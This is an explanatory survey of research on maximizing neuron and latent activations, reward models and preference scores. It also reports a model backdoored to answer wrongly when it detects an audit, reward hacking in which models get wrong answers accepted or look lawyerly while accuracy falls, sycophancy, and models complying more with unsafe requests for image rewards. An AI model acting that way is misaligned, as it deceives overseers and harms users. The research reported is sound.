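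Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO once on each of six other neurons:

| Neuron's layer | Highest activation with perplexity under 100 | Highest activation overall | Perplexity of the highest overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 157,000 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 3,100 |
| 12 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 14,600 |
| 17 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 7,900 |
| 22 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 1,700 |
| 27 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 1,600 |

Requiring readable text lowers the activation only slightly for some neurons but removes most of it for others. For the layer 12 neuron, the fluent and garbled prompts both end in "escaped entirely un", so the search garbled mostly the words before the phrase that mattered for activation.

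At a cross-entropy of 4, EPO's activations for the example neuron were 1 to 1.5 units higher than any found in a scan of 500 million tokens of training data. The team also tested random directions in the model's activity, which represent no particular concept. EPO reached the highest values when its text was unrestricted, but when it had to keep the cross-entropy below 6, it did slightly worse than a scan of 100 million tokens. Most of its advantage on those directions therefore came from text unlike any the model had been trained on.

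The searches were unreliable. Across 60 runs on the example neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, whereas Erhan and colleagues' image searches had mostly produced similar results from run to run.

The language model is also an imperfect prior. Text can have low cross-entropy because it is repetitive, and a model may assign high probability to text that people find strange. In *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran EPO on Google's Gemma 1 2B. The word fragments "increa", "secon" and "maneu" dominated the start of the prompts because the model gave them a high probability there. They also point out that maximizing fluency finds peaks of the model's distribution instead of sampling from it. The same problem led Nguyen and colleagues to switch from searching to sampling.

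### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes any maximizing text hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity $h$ into many directions with only a few active at once, are meant to avoid this:

$$z = \sigma(W h + b), \qquad \hat h = D z + c$$

$W$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ are learned parameters, and $\sigma$ sets weak entries to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is a unit called a latent, and ideally it stands for one concept. The autoencoders that Google released for Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 latents per layer.

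Shabalin and colleagues found that the optimized prompts mostly matched what people would expect from the natural examples that activated a latent most strongly. Optimizing for a latent for the word "quite" gave many repetitions of "quite". Optimizing for a latent they had labeled "something is prohibited" gave prompts about meetings, so they dropped the label. In GPT-2 Small, the first attempt with EPO on a latent for legalization produced a mostly readable prompt that activated the latent more strongly than any example in 3 million tokens.

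*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested such searches more systematically on 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It added two ways to keep the text fluent. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o rewrites the current prompts in more natural language every 50 rounds. In EPO-Inpainting, the search freezes the quarter of the tokens that activate the latent most, along with some random ones, and a second language model fills in the rest.

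They divided each activation by the highest one recorded in a corpus of natural text. For about 100 Gemma latents, the average results were:

| Method | Activation relative to the best natural text |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given a description and examples | 0.45 |
| EPO | 3.1 |
| EPO-Assist | 3.6 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.8 |

These ratios are probably too high for some latents. The natural texts should never score above 1, but one scored 35, so the recorded maximum was evidently too low for some of them. EPO still beat the natural examples for about 95% of latents, a comparison within each latent that doesn't depend on the recorded maximum. However, Graham and colleagues set a loose fluency requirement, accepting a cross-entropy of 3 to 9. At 9, the typical token has a probability of about 1 in 8,000.

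Text optimized for higher activation sometimes still fit the concept. The natural examples that activated one latent most suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, and EPO produced text that activated it more strongly by mentioning famous people from the past.

In another task, the search rewrote one sentence of a story to make a chosen next word more likely. The story was about a healthcare plan that economists found to be "rash" or "sound", and the search had to favor "rash". It wrote a nonsensical sentence that mentioned shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" likely in the sense of a skin condition. In eight of 20 sampled stories, EPO simply inserted the target word. These sentences raised the score, but few people would accept them as solutions.

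### Readable prompts without a fluency penalty

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) asked in *ADAPT* whether fluency helps at all. Using 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, they first examined why GCG often fails. Tokens near the top of its shortlist were hardly more likely to improve a prompt than tokens near the bottom, though the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. Final activations from the same starting prompt also typically differed between runs by 20% of the highest natural activation. Some latents respond to a single token, which is hard to find.

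ADAPT therefore begins with a broad search, which starts from 5,000 single tokens, extends them with tokens that are likely under the language model, and keeps the best prompts. ADAPT reads a latent's activation at the last token, and a search that only adds tokens to the end tends to repeat the trigger word, so ADAPT also inserts tokens in the middle. It then alternates between GCG's swaps and swaps generated by the language model, keeping three groups of prompts separate so that variants of one early success don't replace all the others.

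Its prompts produced stronger activations than GCG's for 70% of the latents and stronger activations than EPO's for 79%. Beating natural text was harder here than in *ContextBench*, partly because the prompts had only 10 tokens and the searches were short. For a readability test, the team started with 50 mostly difficult latents and had to add 10 whose prompts had beaten the best natural example.

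Three raters, one of them an author, scored the prompts for these 60 latents from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern matching the natural examples). GCG's prompts became easier to interpret as their activation rose (correlation 0.65), and those that produced higher activation than the best natural text were overwhelmingly interpretable, though not fluent. A fluency penalty with $\lambda = 1$ did not significantly change the ratings. In a separate test with $\lambda$ at 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, larger penalties lowered the activation. ADAPT's prompts got significantly better ratings than GCG's.

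Fel and colleagues found the reverse for images, where pictures with higher activations looked less like photographs. The vocabulary probably accounts for much of the difference. A search over pixels, which have no meaning individually, can combine imperceptible changes into static. But every token already carries some meaning, and a search limited to tokens can't reach the vectors that Baeumel and colleagues found between them. The raters also judged only whether they could see the pattern, not the quality of the text. For example, ADAPT generated a prompt containing "Stark magnet first unveiled as the" to activate two latents at once, one for Marvel films and one for magnets. The phrase shows both concepts clearly, though it is poorly written.

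In *ContextBench*, five raters scored how natural 80 sentences were. Their average ratings agreed almost perfectly with the sentences' cross-entropy, so a fluency penalty makes text more natural, even if it doesn't make the concept easier to see.

Some of the gibberish may be filler. *Evil twins are not that evil*, a study of unintelligible machine-made prompts in six language models, found that the last token is often intelligible and strongly affects what the model writes. A small share of the earlier tokens could be deleted, and these probably appear only because the search must fill a fixed number of positions.

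### Abstract concepts

Most of these results concern latents for words and topics. In *ContextBench*, activation rose furthest above natural text for latents with a broad vocabulary. The best method averaged about 2 times the natural maximum for latents tied to one word at one position, and 4 to 8 times for latents that respond to many different words across a phrase. Each of these groups had only 2 to 11 latents, but the trend appears for all three versions of EPO. A text can contain far more signs of a broad theme than any ordinary text has, while a single word such as "off" is either present or absent.

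Prompts for abstract concepts vary in readability. Shabalin and colleagues got recognizable prompts for a latent about officials who refuse to release information, but the prompts for two latents related to refusal were incoherent obscenities.

Graham and colleagues had better results with a concept direction. They trained a model to answer science questions wrongly whenever a system log indicated that someone was auditing it. When they searched for text that made wrong answers likely, the results never resembled such a log. They then trained a probe to recognize the logs and searched for text that maximized the model's activation along the probe's direction. These prompts were much closer to real audit logs and produced wrong answers nearly every time. However, training the probe required labeled examples of the trigger they were looking for, which an inspector would not normally have.

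Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, searched for eight-token prompts that, while a model reads a question, push its activity away from a direction for sycophancy, hallucination or a preference for short-term reward. This amounts to maximizing the opposite direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 72% to 50%. At 50%, the model neither favors nor avoids the user's opinion, but a model that answered at random would also score 50%. Searches along random directions left the rate at 74%, so the direction itself mattered.

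Most of the strongest prompts did not make sense. One that reduced sycophancy in Llama, "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher", reads as English but has no visible connection with honesty or flattery. Others took advantage of the answer labels. The sycophantic answer was often labeled "(A)", and some prompts contained a "b", which makes a model more likely to write "B".

Starting from a sensible sentence gave more readable results. The search turned "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully", which left the error rate at 71%, into "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", which lowered it to 52%. The starting sentence restricts the search, as the starting photograph does in DeepDream. Changing the behavior did not require extreme activation either. A rival method, in which GPT-4o criticizes and rewrites an ordinary instruction, lowered the average error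 rate over all tasks and models from 62% with no prompt to 47%, compared with 46% for the two methods of Saini and colleagues.

For a latent tied to a word or topic, a hard search over tokens usually produces that word or related ones, which people can recognize. For sycophancy, it often produces text that changes the measured value without expressing anything like the concept. Saini and colleagues were optimizing away from a trait, and nobody knows what the eight least sycophantic tokens should look like. Their unreadable prompts are therefore weaker evidence of a faulty concept than an image that maximizes "dog" but looks like static. This uncertainty also makes it hard to tell from the text alone whether a search has gone wrong.

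## Maximizing models of human preference, 2022 to 2026

A search is also hard to judge when its target is human preference itself, yet chatbot developers routinely maximize a learned measure of it. They ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, then train a reward model, a network that scores how good an output is, to predict the choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

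Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. An answer that scores two points higher than another should win 88% of the time. The developers then train a chatbot to write answers that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Reward models are only partly comparable to a value feature. Developers usually build a reward model by adding a step to a trained language model that turns its last layer's activity into one number, so the score is a reading along a direction, as it would be for a value feature. But they also adjust the model's weights until the score matches people's choices, whereas a value feature would form while the model learned to predict text. Reward models are therefore good evidence about what happens when an optimizer maximizes a learned measure of human judgment, but weaker evidence about which errors a value feature would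 contain.

### True quality rises, then falls

Asking people to judge a model at every stage of optimization is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as ground truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

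They optimized the proxy's score in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and they keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they train the language model's weights to raise that score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy's score kept climbing.

To measure how far a model had moved, they took the KL divergence between its answers and those of the starting model, and defined the distance $d$ as the square root of that number. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed these curves:

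$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2.5$, roughly the best of 1,400 answers, and returns to its starting level at $d = 5$, roughly the best of 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

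Independent, normally distributed error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If such error varied as much as true quality, half of every gain in the proxy's score would be real and the gold score would never drop. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it far past the point where it helps. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they held up better. A larger language model started out better but reached its peak at almost the same distance.

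The gold standard was a network, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they want. Still, the same pattern has appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimization in those methods, in reinforcement learning, and in choosing among finished answers.

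More human data moves the peak outward, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the optimizer may use. Choosing the best of many draws from a bell curve gives a gain that grows in this slow way, and the comparisons limit how many answers anyone can rank. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimization brings no more real improvement and risks doing harm. Doubling the comparisons therefore raises the useful divergence by only about 0.7.

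They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2 = 0.992$), while a straight line in $M$ fit badly (0.571). A line in $\log M$ fit nearly as well as the square root (0.990), so the data are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root in particular.

### Penalties for distance

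The standard precaution is to subtract the distance from the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a version of

$$r = r_\theta - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference, usually the starting model. The ideal solution is the tilted distribution, with the reference in the role of the natural images.

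Gao and colleagues found that penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping training early. Runs with different penalties had about the same gold score at the same distance from the starting point, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the model can move but does not correct the faulty score.

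Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty works depends on the tail of the reward errors. Suppose a worthless answer with a score of $t$ has a probability of $1/t^2$ under the starting model. A new model that gives this answer with probability $10/t$ gains about 10 points on average. For $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the KL divergence is less than 0.0002, so the penalty is tiny. If the starting probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10. When the errors have heavy tails, as in the first case, a model can earn a very high reward while staying close to its starting point and being no more useful. When the errors have light tails and are unrelated to true quality, relaxing the penalty produces real improvement.

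Two open reward models appear to have light tails, since their scores for 16,000 answers written by Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues also attacked one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, with a faster version of the token-swapping search GCG. The best string scored 2.24, against a baseline of 0.33, but its probability under the language model was about $10^{-582}$. Writing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 and produce a divergence of 13.4, so a distance penalty excludes this kind of gibberish very well. However, Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are unrelated to quality, and they expect some future rewards to have heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes another distance, the Rényi divergence, which limits the influence of extreme scores and rules out unbounded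 rewards under a broad class of tails.

The KL penalty also stays small when a model narrows to a few kinds of answers. If the starting model uses a shortcut in 10% of its answers, a model that uses the shortcut every time has a divergence of only $\log 10$, or 2.3, although it no longer gives any other kind of answer. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this narrowing even without a reward model, in a model trained on math problems with checkable answers. The model settled on patterns that worked on the training problems, and its accuracy on a harder exam fell. Weak penalties only delayed the fall. A penalty ten times the largest of these prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. Mixing correct answers from the earlier model into each training batch worked better.

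In some cases no penalty weight works. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in simple grid worlds: a safe starting policy, one that exploited the faulty reward, and one trained on the true reward. In many runs, no penalty weight ranked the policy trained on the true reward above the other two, because a penalty large enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the improvement. Cannell's critics feared that a prior would have a similar effect.

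Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to steer training toward answers that the proxy scores accurately, without tying the model to its starting point. They argue that exploits are often sharp peaks, where a small change in the answer changes the score a lot, so they penalized the size of the training gradient to favor broad, flat maxima. In one test, a small language model solved school math problems while another model, which had the correct answers, graded it. Ordinary training taught the small model to get wrong answers accepted, and the gradient penalty prevented this. The gradient penalty also did better than a KL penalty across their experiments. The method resembles robust training, but it leaves the scorer unchanged and changes where the search ends up. Ackermann and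 colleagues don't rule out that training could settle in a flat region where the proxy's scores are wrong.

### Scoring every one-word answer

All these searches sample only some of the possible answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) limited answers to one token so they could test them all. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the reply. The vocabularies have about 256,000 tokens in models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 in those built on Meta's Llama 3, including word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code. Because the search is exhaustive and uses no gradients or regularizer, the highest-scoring token is the true maximum over one-token answers.

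The top-ranked entries made sense. The table gives examples from near the top and bottom of the ranking for two models from the same developer, with 2 billion and 3 billion parameters.

| | Built on Gemma 2 | Built on Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top | LOVE (4.56), felicity (4.47), sonder (4.22), HOPE (4.16) | freedom (3.36), LOVE (3.25), LIFE (3.20), imagination (2.84) |
| Near the bottom | raping (−9.63), Hitler (−9.56), murderers (−9.50), ransomware (−9.38) | .assertFalse (−11.43), homosexuals (−11.31), jihadists (−11.06), .startswith (−11.00) |

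"Sonder" is a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Christian and colleagues suggest that the Gemma model's lowest scores reflect training against harmful text, while the Llama model's lowest scores reflect training for helpfulness, since stray code is a useless answer.

The rest of the ranking had more faults than the top answers. Both models ranked terms for minority groups near the bottom, next to slurs and crimes. Christian and colleagues think this happens because such terms appear mostly in the unsafe answers that raters rejected. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After adjusting for how positive each word is, this held for five of the ten models on the "greatest" question and eight on "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?" The ranking for the "worst" question wasn't simply the reverse of the ranking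 for the "greatest" question, since "sonder" and evasions such as "depends" scored well on both.

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used data from a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The models agreed only moderately with the users (0.29 on average) and somewhat more with each other (0.55). Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first out of more than 7,000 items, but one chose "Sports bra" and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". The users ranked "Universe" first, while the models' average rank for it was 320. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among the users and 6,591st among the models. The users were volunteers and not a representative sample, but sampling is unlikely to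 explain a gap that large.

The reward models that ranked close together on a standard benchmark gave similar scores, and the underlying language model explained some of the remaining differences. A reward model's scores therefore seem to depend partly on the language model it was built from, which makes it a somewhat better stand-in for a value feature.

Longer answers brought back the familiar problems. Christian and colleagues ran a modified version of GCG on the Gemma-based model and compared the results to the super-stimuli of vision research. For the "greatest" question, the search found a three-token answer that scored 9.4, about twice the score of the best single token, using the word "LIFE" and the asterisks that mark bold type. For "What is the best thing ever?" a longer search found a text that scored 9.7, which praised "authentic Love" and ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful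 Cheers friend!" One of the highest-scoring answers to the question about the worst thing ended with "This famous response WINS!"

Like the prompts that maximize latents, these strings are ungrammatical but stay on topic. They also contain more of what raters may have liked in ordinary answers, such as bold type, warmth and confidence, than any ordinary answer would.

### Image generators and aesthetic scores

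Image generators match the old experiments more closely, because a researcher can search for the best picture by gradient ascent. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, used FLUX, which turns random noise and a text prompt into a picture in one step. They kept the weights fixed and adjusted the noise for 500 optimization steps to raise a learned score for visual appeal. This is nearly the same method as the 2016 search over a generator's codes, but it maximizes the output of a model of human taste instead of a class output.

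They also measured two scores that the search did not use, ImageReward and HPSv2, which rate image quality and fit to the prompt. The prompts were animal names.

| Condition | Aesthetic score (maximized) | ImageReward (held out) | HPSv2 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 5.99 | 0.83 | 0.296 |
| No penalty | 8.11 | 0.35 | 0.264 |
| Penalty on the noise's mean and variance | 8.14 | 0.42 | 0.274 |
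| Full penalty | 8.44 | 0.84 | 0.293 |

Without a penalty, the pictures developed cartoon-like artifacts. Most of the damage came in the first 100 steps, when ImageReward fell to 0.40 and the aesthetic score rose only to 6.39. Mild optimization brought real gains at first in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, but not here.

The penalty keeps the starting noise similar to the noise used to train the generator, which has an average of zero, a variance of one, and about equal strength at all frequencies. A checkerboard of 1s and −1s has the right average and variance but only one frequency. In a separate test that began from a checkerboard, penalties on simple statistics such as the variance left strong traces of the pattern after 10,000 steps. The full penalty, which also checks the frequencies after shuffling the numbers so that their order can't conceal a pattern, produced a clean image.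 As with photographs, the search can satisfy a loose description of what is typical and still produce something atypical.

With the full penalty, the search reached a higher aesthetic score than without one, unlike the constrained searches of Fel and colleagues. Hwang and colleagues attribute the gain to steadier gradients, but the search ran for only 500 steps, so it is unclear whether the advantage would last. According to *GRPO-Guard* (2025), a heavy KL penalty reduces drift when reinforcement learning trains an image generator, but it can also slow real improvement.

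The choice of target mattered as much as the penalty. When Hwang and colleagues maximized PickScore, which measures fit to the prompt as well as image quality, ImageReward rose from 0.48 to 0.52 and HPSv2 from 0.275 to 0.288 without any penalty. A target that covers more of what people want leaves out fewer qualities that optimization could degrade. But the held-out scores, ImageReward and HPSv2, are also learned from human preferences, so they can't reveal errors they share with PickScore.

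### Normal outputs that suit the scorer

Many of these failures resemble those seen in vision models. The gibberish that Kwa and colleagues found, the longer strings from Christian and colleagues and the cartoon-like artifacts all lie outside the normal data, as static does for an image classifier. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimized answers also formed a cluster far from normal ones in a reward model's compressed internal space, provided that the distance measure accounted for how normal answers vary. Failures of this kind can at least be detected, and a good penalty on unusual outputs can prevent them.

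Optimizing a language model against a reward can produce outputs that look normal or better than normal but are worse, and vision research has no close parallel for this. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a language model through reinforcement learning on legal questions. The model's training reward rose, but its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers became 86 words longer on average and used more citations and legal vocabulary. A score for how lawyerly the text looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, so anyone judging the answers by style would have thought that training was going well.

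Image preference models can score a conventional picture above one that follows the prompt. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote 300 ordinary image captions as prompts for effects that people usually dislike, such as blur, gloom or clashing colors. One prompt was for a dim street with a barely visible red bus that evokes loneliness. HPSv3, a newer preference model, gave 11.89 to a picture that followed the prompt and 14.56 to a conventional picture of the street. It gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, whereas typical polished AI images score 10 to 15.

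In a test with faces, the prompt specified a negative emotion, and the scorer was correct if it rated a face showing that emotion higher than a happy face. The table gives the share of correct choices.

| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, not trained on preferences | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

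HPSv3 chose the happy face 81% of the time when the prompt asked for anger. Guo and colleagues don't regard this as a technical fault, since the models predict average taste, as their makers trained them to do. The error appears only when someone wants something that differs from average taste.

Such errors are harder to guard against than images that look like static. A happy face is a typical image, so a penalty on unusual outputs is unlikely to exclude it. Averaging several scorers won't help if they all learned from similar raters. The preference for cheerful, polished pictures also holds across a wide range of images, so it may be an example of the flat but wrong regions that Ackermann and colleagues could not rule out.

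A generator trained against such a scorer picks up the scorer's preferences. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX that its developers trained partly on an HPSv2 score. When Guo and colleagues asked it for blurred, murky or chaotic pictures, it returned glossy, highly saturated ones, while Flux Krea, a related model trained toward a different aesthetic, followed the instructions. DanceFlux also turned prompts about war, pollution and censorship into softened, attractive images. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's version higher in all 20 pairs the team compared.

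## Maximizing a language model's own preferences and value features, 2024 to 2026

Language models answer fairly consistently when asked to choose between options. Researchers can fit a score to those answers and then search for inputs that maximize it, as Richard Ren and colleagues did with pictures and text in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026). Unlike a reward model, which learns to predict what people choose, this score estimates the language model's own preferences.

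### Fitting a score to a model's choices

Earlier studies asked language models to choose between hypothetical states of the world, but Ren and colleagues wanted preferences over things the model goes through. They put two conversation transcripts into the model's input, formatted as if it had taken part in both, and asked, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" The model had to answer A or B. The conversations fell into more than 300 categories, from clerical chores to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The team also compared images and audio clips, and tested 56 models in all.

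To turn the answers into scores, they gave each experience an average value $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, which allows the model to value the same experience differently from one comparison to the next:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of $z$. If A averages 2 and B averages 1, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose A 76% of the time. If both spreads are 2, that falls to 64%. Adding the same amount to every average doesn't change any of the probabilities, so the choices determine only the differences between the averages. Ren and colleagues used a separate method to find a zero point between good and bad experiences.

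The formula fit the choices well, especially for larger models. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a conversation in which a user shares good personal news scored +2.30, help with code +0.70, a user in crisis −1.34, and a jailbreak attempt −1.63. Ranking the jailbreak attempt below the user in crisis looks odd even before any optimization, because most people would be more troubled by the user in crisis, but the question was about the model's happiness rather than what matters most.

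To check the scores, Ren and colleagues asked models to rate their happiness from 1 to 7 after each experience. These ratings correlated with the fitted scores at 0.47 on average across 42 models. They also gave models a tool for ending conversations, and models tended to end the low-scoring ones more often. In *Do bots feel bad?*, a review of such experiments, the philosopher Williams (2026) notes that this link between low scores and ending conversations was much stronger in some models than in others. A model might also end certain conversations and report disliking them because it has learned that their topics are inappropriate, without being in anything like an unpleasant state.

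In twelve open models, Ren and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the scores from the model's internal activity. The probes predicted 82.9% of choices correctly, compared with 84.6% for the formula fitted directly to the choices. These models therefore contain a direction that tracks their preferences. But the researchers did not steer along it, so the probes don't show that it causes the choices.

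### Searching for the most preferred picture

When a model must choose between two images, the probability that it picks a given one changes smoothly with that image's pixels, so backpropagation can compute the gradient. Ren and colleagues used gradient steps to make images that models strongly prefer, which they call euphorics. They adjusted all 196,608 values of each 256-by-256 color image, using the forced choice as the only training signal.

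The images look like high-frequency noise to people. Models' descriptions of them included "Adorable kittens and cats, baby pandas, peacocks", a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, and a Buddha in a lush garden with deer and butterflies. Running the search in reverse gave "dysphorics", which models described as distorted faces, blood and crawling ants.

The detailed figures here come from *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the paper. The search started from random noise and ran for 500 steps. For Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, an open Alibaba model that accepts images, the score began around −2, passed the best natural image at about step 75, and leveled off near +4.5. The team then had models rank 30 images together with 644 text descriptions. The euphoric images ranked above 97 to 100% of the texts, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". The dysphoric images ranked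 below 99% of them, including one about an asteroid destroying the Earth.

Other measures moved too, although the search had not optimized them:

| Measure | Comparison | With euphoric images |
|---|---|---|
| Model's rating of its own happiness, 1 to 7 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Share of experiences that were not clearly negative | 79.3% | 96.3% |
| Share of choices for the euphoric "door" over 100 rounds | 25% (chance) | 61%, 78% and 82% in three models |

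In the last test, three models each chose repeatedly among four unlabeled options, which led to euphoric, pleasant natural, unpleasant natural or dysphoric images. Each model had to try every option once and could then choose freely, and all three came to favor the euphoric images. The text that models wrote also became more positive, while their scores on five standard ability tests did not fall meaningfully, so general confusion is unlikely to explain the results. Models also complied more often with unsafe requests when the researchers offered euphoric images as a reward, usually by less than 10 percentage points.

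The images did not transfer, however. One optimized for a particular model had little or no effect on others.

### A real preference or a misread picture

Ren and colleagues argue that the measures moved together because they reflect the same underlying property. If the model's choices, ratings and writing were unrelated, optimizing the choices should not have changed the ratings or the writing.

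But the measures would also move together if the search had fooled the part of the model that interprets pictures. If a model mistakes static for a litter of kittens, it will choose the picture, rate itself happier and write cheerfully, all because of the same error. Its preference for kittens could be real even though the picture is an adversarial example. The lack of transfer supports this reading, because patterns that reflect real regularities in photographs often fool several classifiers, whereas the "adversarial bugs" described earlier exploit one set of weights.

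The model mistaking the images for kittens can't fully explain their scores, though, because they scored far higher than the best natural image. Perhaps the model detects more kittens, pandas and smiles at once than any photograph contains. That would make the image a super-stimulus, which is also how Williams describes euphorics. Or part of the score may come from patterns unrelated to the model's description of the image.

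One way to find out would be to enter the model's own description of a euphoric image as text in the same ranking. If the model prefers the image for its kittens and gardens, the description should also rank near the top. If it ranks far lower, most of the preference must come from something the model did not describe. The layer-by-layer comparison that Geirhos and colleagues used on classifiers would also show whether a euphoric image activates the model the way photographs of kittens do.

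Williams proposes experiments that don't use images. Researchers could hold a conversation fixed, steer along the direction that the probes found, and see whether the model becomes more likely to end the conversation. In a "painkiller test", the model would get three buttons without being told what they do. One would add to the direction, one would subtract from it, and one would do nothing. A model with a real preference about its own state should learn to keep pressing the first, especially if it starts from a low state. The four-door experiment was similar, but its options led to images, which a model can misread, whereas these buttons would change its internal state directly.

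Even a positive result could reflect a role the model is playing. Asking a model which experience made it happier assumes that it can be happy, and it may answer as a character who can. Williams cites a 2026 study by Gilg, Beckmann, Paleka and Butlin, which found that models' preferences, and the internal direction that tracks them, change with the character the model plays. Anyone who maximized such a direction would need to know whose preferences it tracked.

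### Readable text, strange rankings

For text, Ren and colleagues used reinforcement learning, because a token can't change gradually as a pixel can. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an inverted version of the method, which searches for the text a model prefers least. A small language model writes candidate texts, and the target model compares each one with a few reference items. The small model receives a reward when the target ranks its text worst. The search also keeps a self-updating buffer so that the texts become steadily more extreme. Finding the most preferred text only requires reversing the reward. The search needs access only to the target's answers, not its weights.

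One text this method found for Qwen 2.5 72B begins "Warm sunlight filtering through leaves, gentle breeze" and goes on to children's laughter, fresh bread, soft grass, a loved one's hand, friends and a cup of tea. It ends with thirteen words and phrases for contentment, including "safe, loved, happy". Each image could appear in an ordinary diary, but so many rarely appear together.

The text is readable partly because a language model wrote it, but that alone may not have been enough. According to *When Will Enough Be Enough?* (theposthumanist, 2026), a commentary on the paper, Ren and colleagues also required the text to describe something that could plausibly happen. Without this requirement, the most preferred texts did not look human. The requirement limited how far reinforcement learning could move the model's writing away from ordinary text.

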